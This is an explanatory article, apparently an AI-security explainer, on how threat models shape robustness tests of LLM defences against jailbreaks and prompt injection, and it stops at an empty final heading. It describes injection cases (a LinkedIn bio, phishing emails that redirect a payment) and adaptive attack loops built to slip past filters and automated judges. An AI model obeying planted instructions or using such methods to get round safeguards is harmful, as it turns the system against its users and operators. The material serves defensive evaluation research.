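# How adversarial robustness evaluations of AI defences depend on the threat models they test

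## What is a threat model, and what does a robustness test measure?

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps working as intended when someone is deliberately trying to make it fail. Research on it developed around image classifiers, which an attacker can cause to mislabel a picture by altering it slightly. The problem now affects everyday business because companies let large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, answer customers, read mail and carry out tasks. A defence is any measure meant to stop people misusing or hijacking such a system. Companies sell defences and publish test results for them, usually as the share of attacks that succeeded.

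Older robustness tests on image classifiers had clear rules. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one, in which the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 and succeeded if the model mislabelled the image. With a language model, the attacker can type anything, and people may disagree about whether the reply is harmful. A percentage from a robustness test therefore means little until the reader knows which attacker the testers had in mind.

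### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. ACS's *When AI chatbots go bad* describes how, in January 2024, a customer of the parcel firm DPD told its chatbot to disregard its rules, and the bot then swore and wrote a haiku about how useless the company was. Developers worry more about requests for help with weapons or crime, and most of all about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden behaviours.

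In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material an AI system reads, such as an email or web page, and those instructions turn the system against its user. A software developer tired of recruitment spam put one in a LinkedIn profile: any AI reading the page was to address its owner as "My Lord" and write in Old English. At least one recruiter's software obeyed, according to Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio*. The trick works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, a flaw that NIST (2025), the US standards agency, compares to the one behind decades of attacks on databases. (NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, and uses "direct" for instructions that the user types.)

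The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a prompt injection. A defence built for one may give no protection against the other.

### Kinds of defence

The easiest defence to add is more text in the prompt. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people tried to hijack a simulated email assistant. One of the contest's defences, spotlighting, wraps incoming emails in markers and tells the model not to follow any instructions inside them. Another method repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request is the last thing the model reads.

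Developers can also change the model itself. Safety training teaches it to refuse certain requests, and adversarial training does this using examples of attacks, so the model learns to resist them.

A classifier is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe and blocks the unsafe ones. It is popular because the buyer can add it to an existing system. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined four classifiers, three of which were made by training a small language model on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks.

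Secret checks rely on information the attacker presumably does not know. One that Nasr and colleagues describe asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model does not repeat the key, the text has probably diverted it, and the system flags the text.

Limits on permissions apply even after an attack has fooled the model. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), a study of attacks on real email agents, notes that an agent's permissions limit the damage an attack can do. An agent that cannot send mail, for example, cannot forward an inbox to a stranger. Requiring a person to approve payments limits damage in the same way.

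Operators often stack several of these, and then even the order of the layers becomes something to test.

### The five parts of a threat model

A threat model is a description of the attacker assumed in a test. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat it as part of the defence itself, because a security claim should be falsifiable. Nobody can check the claim "This filter stops attacks", which is either too vague to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with enough power can always get past the filter. They define a threat model by the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For reading test results, it helps to split capabilities into access and budget, and to add the testers' rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded. Changing any of these five elements can change the result even if the defence stays the same.

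The attacker's goal can affect how safe a model looks in a test. At three of the four difficulty levels in the email contest, the attacker had to make the assistant send a fixed word to a fixed address. At the fourth, the attacker had to make it find a profit forecast in another email and send that out. Against Phi-3, one of the two models in the contest, fewer teams succeeded at the fourth level. If the organisers had tested only data theft, Phi-3 would have looked safer.

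Knowledge covers what the attacker has learned about the defence. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of stacked defences, isolates the effect of this knowledge by keeping the agent, tools and defences the same across tests. One set of tests uses a fixed collection of attacks, while others use attacks built by someone who knows which defences are in place and in what order. The paper concludes that these settings "measure different questions". Security engineers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a defence works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep some secrets, if they are easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. This allows a secret password but not a secret filter design. The organisers of the email contest came close to following this rule. They explained how the defences worked but withheld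 the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the exact markers and the names of the assistant's tools.

Access is what the attacker can observe and alter. A white-box attacker can see the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. *LocalAlign* (2026) and *ARGUS* (2025) both propose defences against prompt injection, but the first assumes a white-box attacker and the second a black-box one, so their percentages are not a sound basis for ranking them. Carlini and colleagues point out that a defence that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, but not necessarily the reverse. More access does not always make a test more informative. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticises earlier work for letting the attacker alter the agent's surroundings at will, which helps in validating a defence but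 overstates what real attackers can do. The attacker in *Your Mailbox Is Mine* has much less access, knowing only the victim's address and being able to send mail to it. Such an attacker may never see the agent's replies.

An attacker's budget includes attempts, time, computing power and money. Abdelnabi and colleagues set no penalty for failed attempts. Successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier, and 506 against a language model that the organisers had prompted to spot injections, with enormous variation between teams. With a lower limit on attempts, the test would have recorded fewer breaks, even though neither defence would have been stronger. Some testers therefore report ASR@k, the share of scenarios broken at least once within k attempts. Nasr and colleagues instead give the attacker ample computing power, because they want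 to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort that takes.

A robustness test also needs a success criterion. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) uses about the clearest one available, counting an attack as successful when an exact secret string appears in the model's reply. Jailbreak tests rarely have such a clear criterion. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some studies count any reply that is not an explicit refusal, others require a real attempt at an answer, and the strictest require a reply that achieves the harmful purpose.

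In the first phase of the email contest, two reasonable criteria gave very different success rates. Of about 371,000 submissions, roughly 41,000 (11 per cent) led the assistant to call its email-sending tool. But a detector had flagged most of those emails. Only about 3,000 submissions, less than 1 per cent of the total, escaped detection and also made the assistant send the right content to the right address.

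A threat model also determines what a test leaves out. The MLCommons benchmark, from an industry consortium, covers one text prompt and one reply at a time. It openly excludes long conversations, images, agents that use tools, and tampering with training data. If an attacker uses a route outside the stated threat model, Carlini and colleagues would not call that a break of the defence, because its designers made no claim about that route. This is fair to researchers, but a company whose mail leaks that way is still harmed. An untested threat model is a kind of attacker or route of attack that could matter in use but for which no adequate test exists.

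### Static evaluation, adaptive attacks and red-teaming

Once testers have fixed the threat model, they need to choose attacks. In a static evaluation, they do this without reference to the defence they are testing, usually by drawing on an attack suite, a fixed collection of attacks that serves as a test set. In the MLCommons benchmark, for example, Maple and colleagues sent 264 hazardous requests to eight openly available models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08 per cent to 18.65 per cent.

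The second of those numbers is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker succeeds:

ASR = successful attacks ÷ attacks evaluated

The first number matters too, because these models gave some unsafe answers without any attack at all.

Static evaluations take few resources, are repeatable, and apply the same test to every system. Their limits depend partly on coverage, which is the share of distinct attack techniques that a test includes, or that succeed in it. The MLCommons classification contains seventeen mechanisms in eight categories. The MLCommons benchmark implements twelve attacks and assigns each to a single mechanism, so at least five mechanisms are untested.

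An adaptive attack is one designed or revised to beat the particular defence under test. Carlini and colleagues regard evaluation without such attacks as "of very limited utility", and adaptive attacks have since broken many published defences. Their view rests on the difference between average and worst cases. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the fault. That failure rate might be good enough if inputs arrived at random, but an attacker searches for the input that fails.

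Red-teaming means organised attempts by people or AI systems to break a system before real attackers do. The term does not specify how well the attackers adapt to the defence. A red team can run through a list of old tricks, or it can study the defence and probe it for weeks. In the email contest, which was a form of red-teaming, both sides could adapt. After the first phase, the organisers strengthened the defences, blocked close copies of earlier attacks, and invited people to try again. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, the attacker was an AI red-teamer that a human researcher steered.

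### False alarms and lost usefulness

A filter that blocks every email and an assistant that refuses every request both have an attack success rate of zero. Maple and colleagues call such an assistant "vacuously safe". Evaluations therefore also need to measure, at a minimum, how often the defence blocks something harmless and how well the system still does its job.

Attacks are hard to tell apart from ordinary email because ordinary email is full of instructions. "Please send the contract to Anna today" could be a colleague's request or an attack, and the wording alone may not show which. Many classifiers give each message a score, and the operator chooses the score at which to block. After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the first-phase attacks with the text classifiers' threshold set so high that the classifiers flagged none of a set of harmless test emails. At that setting,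 they caught between 60 and 68 per cent of the attacks. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also block more genuine mail. During the contest, the organisers had aimed to keep false alarms below 5 per cent. At a rate of 5 per cent, someone who receives a hundred legitimate emails a day would lose five of them.

A defence can also make an assistant less useful without raising false alarms. When Phi-3 had to handle many emails at once with spotlighting switched on, almost no attack succeeded. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that the model may have been unable to make sense of the complicated formatting. If so, the low attack success rate does not count in the defence's favour. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) therefore recommends measuring usefulness both on clean inputs and under attack. A defence that spots the injection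 but abandons the user's task fails by the second measure.

A good result on a jailbreak test also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is robust. Three of the eight models in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones. These models may be robust, but they may instead have failed to understand the disguised prompts, or be refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests in the same style. The benchmark cannot yet show which explanation is correct.

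### A fictional vendor and its email filter

A hypothetical company sells a filter for an email-reading agent. The agent summarises the inbox, searches old messages, and drafts and sends replies. The filter is a classifier that reads each incoming email before the agent does and blocks any that it labels as a prompt injection. The company reports that it ran 1,000 known injections against the filter and that 2 got through, an attack success rate of 0.2 per cent.

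In October 2026, the security firm Barracuda described phishing emails that contained both a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the AI to add a fake priority task that changed a supplier's payment details.

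A buyer who has only the vendor's figure does not know:

- where the 1,000 injections came from, and how many different techniques they represent;
- whether the vendor used the same emails, or near copies, to build the filter;
- what the people who wrote them knew about the filter, and whether anyone rewrote an email after the filter blocked it;
- how many attempts each attacker had;
- what the injections were trying to achieve, whether stealing data, redirecting a payment or deleting mail;
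- whether "got through" means that the filter missed the email or that the agent went on to obey it;
- which model ran the agent, and what permissions it had;
- whether the test included attachments, images and linked web pages, or only the text of emails;
- how many genuine emails the filter blocked, and whether the agent still did its work;
- who ran the test, when, and on which version of the product.

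## Why can a defence pass every known attack and still be weak?

An attack suite measures how often a fixed sample of attacks succeeds. An attacker needs only one attack that works, and can look for it outside the sample. A defence can therefore stop nearly every attack in a suite and still fail against a new one.

### Average success and worst-case success

Let X be the set of goals an attacker might have, K the suite of known attacks, and A the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. Let s(x, a) be 1 if attack a achieves goal x against the defence, and 0 if it fails. A static evaluation typically reports an average:

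average success = Σ s(x, a) ÷ (number of goals × number of attacks in K), summed over every x in X and every a in K

Security depends on the best attack available for each goal:

worst-case success = Σ max s(x, a) ÷ number of goals, summed over every x in X, with the maximum taken over every a in A

Suppose the 1,000 injections that the fictional vendor used to test its email filter consisted of 50 techniques, each written for 20 goals. Two injections got through, so the average success rate is 0.2 per cent. Someone then discovers a 51st technique that works for 19 of the 20 goals. The worst-case success rate was therefore at least 95 per cent even before the discovery. Adding the new technique to the suite raises the average only to 21 in 1,020, or 2.1 per cent, because the average still includes the 50 techniques that mostly fail, which a real attacker would drop.

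Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend finding the most successful attack for each test case and averaging those results. On the enlarged suite, this gives at least 95 per cent. Even this figure is a minimum, because K is only part of A and the best attack in the suite may be weaker than the best one available. Testing can show that a defence is weak, but if testers fail to break it, they may have missed an attack that would. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this as an asymmetry between an attacker, who has to find one way through, and a defender, who has to show that there is none.

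Image classifiers can perform well on average and still fail in the worst case. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) added artificial snow to photographs. Randomly placed snow had little effect on the classifiers. When an algorithm adjusted the snowflakes to cause mistakes, the classifiers made confident errors, even though the snow was lighter. A test with random snow would have measured robustness to weather but provided little evidence of robustness to an attacker.

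### Four causes of the gap

A defence may do well on a test suite because its designers used the same attacks, or similar ones, to build it. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tested a small classifier on a random tenth of the training pool, which had been held back for testing, and it was 100 per cent accurate in every run. But the prompts came from shared templates, so the test prompts looked much like those in training. When the researchers excluded three types of attack from training and drew most of the test attacks from those types, accuracy fell to 75.5 per cent.

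*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found the same problem across 18 datasets. It measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. AUCs were 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher in standard testing, where every dataset supplies both training and test examples, than in tests on datasets the classifier had never seen. This is partly because datasets have recognisable styles. A classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6 per cent of the time. A detector can use those styles as a shortcut, which stops working when a real attacker writes differently.

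As Nasr and colleagues point out, the prompts in fixed datasets worked against some earlier model when researchers published them. Developers of later models can read the same publications. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success generally fell as the models got newer. The paper takes this as a sign of better safety training. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if developers had mainly taught their models to recognise famous jailbreaks. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed templates almost never worked on either model, while attacks that used the model's replies to choose the next attempt sometimes did.

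Security testers have had this problem before. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) notes that datasets collected in the early 1990s to test intrusion detectors were obsolete within two years but stayed in use for over a decade.

**The attacker moves after the defender.** In a static evaluation, the designers choose a defence that stops attacks that already exist. Once the defence is in use, attackers can adapt to it. Advertisers, for example, alter the pixels in their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier adverts. If the designers then change the defence, attackers can adapt again, and the old test result no longer applies.

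A defence can pass a large test and still be weak if the test covers too few kinds of attack. A thousand test emails may be variations on five tricks, and adding more variations makes the average more precise without testing the defence against other tricks. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on jailbreaks, compared 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that many benchmarks cover only a narrow range of attacks and a few models. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turned 30 published jailbreaks into runnable code, tried them on ten models, and found that small or old test suites miss weaknesses specific to one model and one kind of attack.

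### How defences for image classifiers failed

Researchers learned much of this through failures with image classifiers. The standard white-box attack on a classifier uses its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient, and repeats. A defence can stop this search by making the gradient useless, even though the images that fool the classifier still exist.

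Athalye and colleagues called this effect "obfuscated gradients". They examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. The papers all claimed, without mathematical proof, that their defences withstood white-box attackers. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially while keeping to each original paper's threat model.

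One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, like the level on a thermometer. The encoded brightness rises in steps, which have no useful gradient. The defence's designers reported 50 per cent accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues left the defence in place but calculated the gradient as if the steps were a smooth ramp, and accuracy fell to 0 per cent. The designers had also reported 80 per cent accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training. The new attack reduced this to 30 per cent, which was worse than adversarial training alone.

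Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers had said that an attack accounting for many of these random choices was "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues built such an attack by averaging the gradient over random samples, and it reduced accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero.

The two defences that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training, and their claims held up. These claims were modest, since the models still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. But the result shows that a strong adaptive test can distinguish defences whose claims hold from those whose claims fail.

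In 2019, Carlini and colleagues drew on such experiences to warn that existing attacks, which were developed against existing defences, may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to its security. Testers therefore need to check the attack as well as the defence. A white-box attacker has more information than a black-box one, so if the black-box attack does better, something is probably wrong with the white-box attack. An attack that may change an image without limit should always succeed, because it can replace the whole picture. If it fails, it isn't working properly. Their paper includes a long checklist of such tests, but they advise against following it mindlessly, since a useless defence could satisfy every item.

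Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past every one, even though almost all had already undergone some adaptive testing.

One of these defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to an image can make the output jump and the gradient at any single point is misleading. Its designers reported 50.0 per cent accuracy under attack for the version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16 per cent.

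The original testers often failed to break a defence because they reused an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting it to the new one. Such an attack was adaptive against the defence it was designed for, but it is only a known attack when reused on another. The attacks that succeeded were usually simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, so adding one stronger attack to a standard suite would not have solved the problem.

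### ImageNet-UA and unforeseen attacks

The attacks in these studies all stayed within the threat model that each defence's designers had chosen, usually small changes to pixels. Kang and colleagues looked outside it with ImageNet-UA, a test framework that measures robustness to "unforeseen" attacks, meaning ones that the designers of a defence did not know about. They trained 48 models against eight types of attack, including warping the image, altering its JPEG compression, and adding fog or snow.

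At the time, adversarial training most commonly used L-infinity attacks, which limit how far any one pixel can change. Kang and colleagues trained models against increasingly large L-infinity attacks, then tested them on L-infinity attacks and on six other types. A score of 100 on their scale means a model does about as well as models trained specifically against the attack being tested.

| Size of L-infinity attacks in training | Score against L-infinity attacks | Mean score against six other types |
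|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training at sizes up to 4 helped against these attacks overall. Beyond size 8, the models became so specialised that they got worse at resisting the other types. A tester who used only L-infinity attacks would choose the model trained at size 16, although the model trained at size 4 does better against the unforeseen attacks.

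Training on a second type of attack added little protection against unforeseen ones. The best model trained on L2 attacks, which limit the total change across the image, had a mean score of 50.7 on the six other types. Training on L2 and L-infinity attacks together took twice as much computing power and raised the best score only to 50.9. In a separate comparison of models without adversarial training, AugMix, which trains a model on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised the score from 13.2 to 23.2. This suggests that making a model better in general can provide some protection against unforeseen attacks, though 23.2 is still low.

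In a later version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to nineteen attacks and chose eight for the main benchmark. One model trained against L-infinity attacks classified 38.9 per cent of images correctly under such an attack, but averaged only 10.0 per cent on the eight unforeseen attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer classifier without adversarial training, scored 0.0 per cent under the L-infinity attack and averaged 19.2 per cent on the unforeseen ones. Robustness to the two kinds of attack was correlated across models, but the usual L-infinity test would have ranked the adversarially trained model higher, even though it did worse against unforeseen attacks.

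The average of 19.2 per cent also hides large differences between attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large scored 39.1 per cent against warping but 0.0 per cent against the JPEG attack, and an attacker who could choose would use JPEG. ImageNet-UA is a better test than a single type of attack because it includes more types and optimises each attack against the model being tested. But its list of types is still fixed, and it no longer measures robustness to unforeseen attacks once designers train on them, which is why Kang and colleagues ask designers not to.

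### When robustness carries over

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) gives conditions under which robustness to one set of attacks extends to a larger set. The source threat model, S, is the one used in training, and the target threat model, T, is the one the real attacker uses. Each specifies which altered versions of an input the attacker can produce. L_S(f) is the expected loss (a measure of error) of model f when the attacker always picks the worst version that S allows, and L_T(f) is the same for T.

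If T lies entirely within S, the real attacker is no stronger than the one the designers prepared for, and L_T(f) can't exceed L_S(f). The attacker is unforeseen when T contains everything in S and more. In that case, the difference between the true loss and the loss measured on a sample, written L̂_S(f), has two parts:

L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) = [L_T(f) − L_S(f)] + [L_S(f) − L̂_S(f)]

More data of the same kind can reduce the part on the right, which comes from having a limited sample, but not the part on the left, which comes from preparing for the wrong attacker. If the fictional vendor tested its filter on 10,000 known injections instead of 1,000, it would know more precisely how the filter handles known injections but no more about how it handles new ones.

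To limit the left-hand part, Dai and colleagues divide the model into a feature extractor h, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a classifier that makes a decision from them. They define variation, V(h, T), as the largest distance between the features of any two versions of an input that T allows, averaged over inputs. If the classifier's output changes by at most σ per unit of change in the features, and the loss by at most ρ per unit of change in the output, then:

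L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

In other words, if nothing the attacker does can move the features very far, the loss can't rise very much.

Designers who don't know T can't calculate V(h, T). They can calculate V(h, S), but this helps only if a rule links the two. Dai and colleagues call such a rule an expansion function. It sets an upper limit on variation under T for any given variation under S, and that limit shrinks to zero as variation under S does. They prove that one exists for a simple class of models with linear feature extractors, when the attacks are limited by standard measures of pixel change. In general, none exists if S contains only unaltered inputs, because variation under S is then always zero, whatever the model would do under attack.

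In their experiments, a model trained on small L2 attacks correctly classified 66.65 per cent of images under those attacks. When the attacker could also use larger pixel changes, warping or recolouring, and pick whichever worked on each image, accuracy fell to 0.33 per cent. On another dataset, the corresponding figures for the same kind of training were 84.99 and 0.00 per cent. Adding a penalty for variation during training raised accuracy against the wider set of attacks to 11.77 per cent on the first dataset and 6.80 per cent on the second, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about three or four percentage points.

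The theory suggests how to improve robustness, but not yet how to guarantee it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be too loose to predict the actual loss, and that nobody has shown whether an expansion function exists for neural networks in general. Applying the theory to an email filter would be harder still, because the set of images within a certain distance of a photograph is easy to define, but there is no comparable definition of all the emails an attacker might write.

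### The case for static suites

Static suites are still useful. Carlini and colleagues note that an "unfortunately large number of defenses" have been broken by existing, unmodified attacks. Running known attacks takes little effort and can find such failures, and a defence that fails them does not need a more sophisticated test. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, 20 of the 30 published attacks succeeded at least half the time on six or more of the ten models, so passing a broad suite is not trivial.

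A fixed suite is also good at detecting regressions, where an update makes a system worse. If the fictional vendor reruns its 1,000 injections after every update and the number getting through jumps from 2 to 60, the update is the likely cause. Adaptive testing is less suited to this, because a change in the result might mean only that the attackers did better than last time.

Fixed tests also make it easier to compare products, as Maple and colleagues did with their eight models. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence using the procedures in its original paper, and they warn that their adaptive results may not be comparable across defences. A buyer choosing between two filters may therefore learn something from a shared test suite that separate red-team reports would not show, provided neither vendor trained on the suite.

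Many attackers are opportunists who copy an attack from the internet and send it to thousands of people, so a static test suite imitates them reasonably well. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have practical value against some unsophisticated attacks, even though adaptive attackers can beat them. Carlini and colleagues, however, see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Their position makes sense for a researcher claiming that a defence is secure. But a company that receives a hundred copied attacks for every original one has good reason to care about the copies too, even though the original may do the most damage.

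How long a test suite remains useful depends on who can train on it. Maple and colleagues expect developers to increasingly configure their systems to refuse prompts that look like known jailbreaks, so they may begin testing separately whether a system refuses because of the disguise or because of the harmful request inside it. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* warns that a model may score better just by learning a benchmark's format, without having seen the questions. Evaluators would learn more from a good score if they withheld some attack types from the defence's developers and replaced those types regularly.

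## How is an adaptive evaluation carried out, and how strong should its attacker be?

In an adaptive evaluation, testers study a particular defence and try to break it. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers who have just built a defence to try as hard as they can to show that it doesn't work. This is difficult to do well, because a failed attack looks the same whether the defence is strong or the tester made a mistake.

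### From claim to report

Testers begin by writing down the claim they want to refute. For the fictional vendor's email filter, the claim might be that an attacker cannot make the agent send data to an outside address, even if they can email the user, know how the filter works and can try 1,000 messages on a copy of the product. This claim covers all five parts of a threat model, and a single email could disprove it.

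Testers then study the defence and ask why known attacks fail against it. A filter trained on known injections, for example, may look for text that openly tells the agent to ignore its user, so testers might try instructions that read like routine office procedure. They need to attack the whole product, because an email that gets past the filter must still persuade the agent. Preparation can take longer than the attack. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as testing them, and urge researchers to release their code.

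The attack is usually a loop, which Nasr and colleagues divide into four steps: propose, score, select and update. To attack the email filter, a tester would write several emails, run each through the filter and the agent, measure how close each came to working, keep the best, and use them to write the next batch.

Scoring is often the hardest step. If the score records only success or failure, all failed emails score the same and the search is little better than guessing. Testers therefore need a measure of partial progress, such as the suspicion score the filter gave each email. In one of their attacks, Nasr and colleagues used a language model to grade each attempt from 1 to 10 based on the target system's response.

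The loop optimises for a high score, which doesn't always mean a real success, so people have to check the results. In one experiment, an attacking model had to make another model print a target phrase, and could choose both the phrase and the text around it. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue repetitions. This scored well but provided almost no information about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

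The final report should describe the attacks, their settings, the number of attempts and the failures. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, carefully adapted attacks to a long table of similar ones.

### Access levels and search methods

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access: white-box and two kinds of black-box. A black-box attacker with scores sees the model's output and the probabilities the model gives to possible words or labels. A generation-only attacker sees only the final text or decision, as an ordinary chatbot user does.

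Their four families of attack differ in the access and resources they need:

| Family | How it finds attacks | Minimum access | Example of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Calculates which changes to the text should help most | Gradients from the model | 500 steps of 512 queries each to produce one short string |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains an attacking model by rewarding its successes | Final output | 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case, plus training |
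| Search | Has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts | Final output | Up to 800 queries for each scenario |
| Human | Relies on people's creativity and trial and error | Final output | More than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes |

Extra access can still help attacks that don't require it. Nasr and colleagues scored attempts in their reinforcement-learning attacks partly by the probability the target model assigned to the attacker's desired text. An attacker who sees only the model's generated text doesn't have access to that probability.

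Gradient attacks work well on images because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount. Text is harder to attack this way because words are discrete, and a small edit can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and used one against only one of the twelve defences they tested. A white-box test of a language model should therefore also include the other methods, since an attacker who can see the model's internals can also send it messages.

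### Judges that can be fooled

A search can produce thousands of replies, too many for people to read. Ordinary software can rarely check whether a jailbreak succeeded, so testers often use an automated judge, which may be a classifier or a general chat model with grading instructions.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four such judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4 per cent of the harmful replies, but 16.5 per cent of the replies it flagged were not harmful. Three chat models raised fewer false alarms in total but caught only 65, 17 and 6 per cent of the harmful replies. The same defence could therefore look very weak when judged by the classifier and very strong when judged by the weakest chat model. The chat models were small and Gao had not tuned their instructions, so larger models with tuned instructions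 may make fewer mistakes.

Gao then added harmless text around harmful replies without changing the harmful part. One refusal sentence at the start reversed the chat models' correct verdicts in 39 to 88 per cent of cases. It rarely changed the classifier's verdicts, but a gradient attack on the classifier reversed 21 of 30. Two people checked 80 of the reversed verdicts and found that all the replies still contained the harmful material, although the refusal sentence had misled one checker twice.

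Judges can also make attacks look better than they are, especially when the attacker has many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 1 per cent of harmless replies as harmful, and the attacker makes 100 independent attempts at each request. Even if every reply is harmless, the chance of at least one false success is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found that judges' false alarms particularly inflated the success rate of Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 randomly varied attempts at a request. Measured against 6,642 human-checked labels, the automated judges they tested did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample was a hard one, though, because it contained only replies that another automated judge had already called harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals.

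Checking every reported success by hand catches false alarms but not missed attacks, so testers should also read a sample of the reported failures. Some replies need an expert to judge them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's AI red team found automated judges work well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons.

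### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack is evidence of a strong defence only if the same attack would have beaten a weak one. Carlini and colleagues suggest several ways to check this. They wrote them for image classifiers, but most also apply to language models:

- Double the number of steps. If the success rate rises, the search had not finished.
- Switch the defence off. If the attack still fails, it probably isn't working.
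- Try any new attack on a defence that other researchers have already broken, or on one built to be weak.
- If the defence makes random choices, fix them at one value. The attack should then succeed, and testers can restore the randomness gradually.
- Try random guessing. If it finds successes that the main attack missed, the main attack needs improvement.

The number of training steps can greatly affect an evaluation's result. Nasr and colleagues trained a model to attack Data Sentinel, a defence that uses a secret key. The model scored badly at first, found a few partial successes midway through training, and then improved quickly until it had an attack that worked. If the researchers had stopped training early, the defence would have looked strong.

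Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, show how an unsuitable training method can produce the same false impression. They trained a language model to write prompt injections using GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The attacking model writes a group of attempts, each of which earns a reward *r* of 1 for success or 0 for failure. GRPO then calculates each attempt's "advantage":

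advantage = (*r* − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

(A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero.) Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and each group contains ten, this will happen in about 99 per cent of groups. When an attempt does succeed, the model may then produce only close copies of it.

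Yin and colleagues changed standard GRPO to reward variety when the attempts became too similar and to give rare successes more weight. They tested the result on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. Averaged over 13 sets of tasks, standard GRPO succeeded in 5 per cent of single attempts and the improved version in 87 per cent, as scored by an automated judge. A tester who tried only standard GRPO could have concluded that the defence was strong, when in fact the attacker had been poorly trained.

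### RAISED and the limits of its claim

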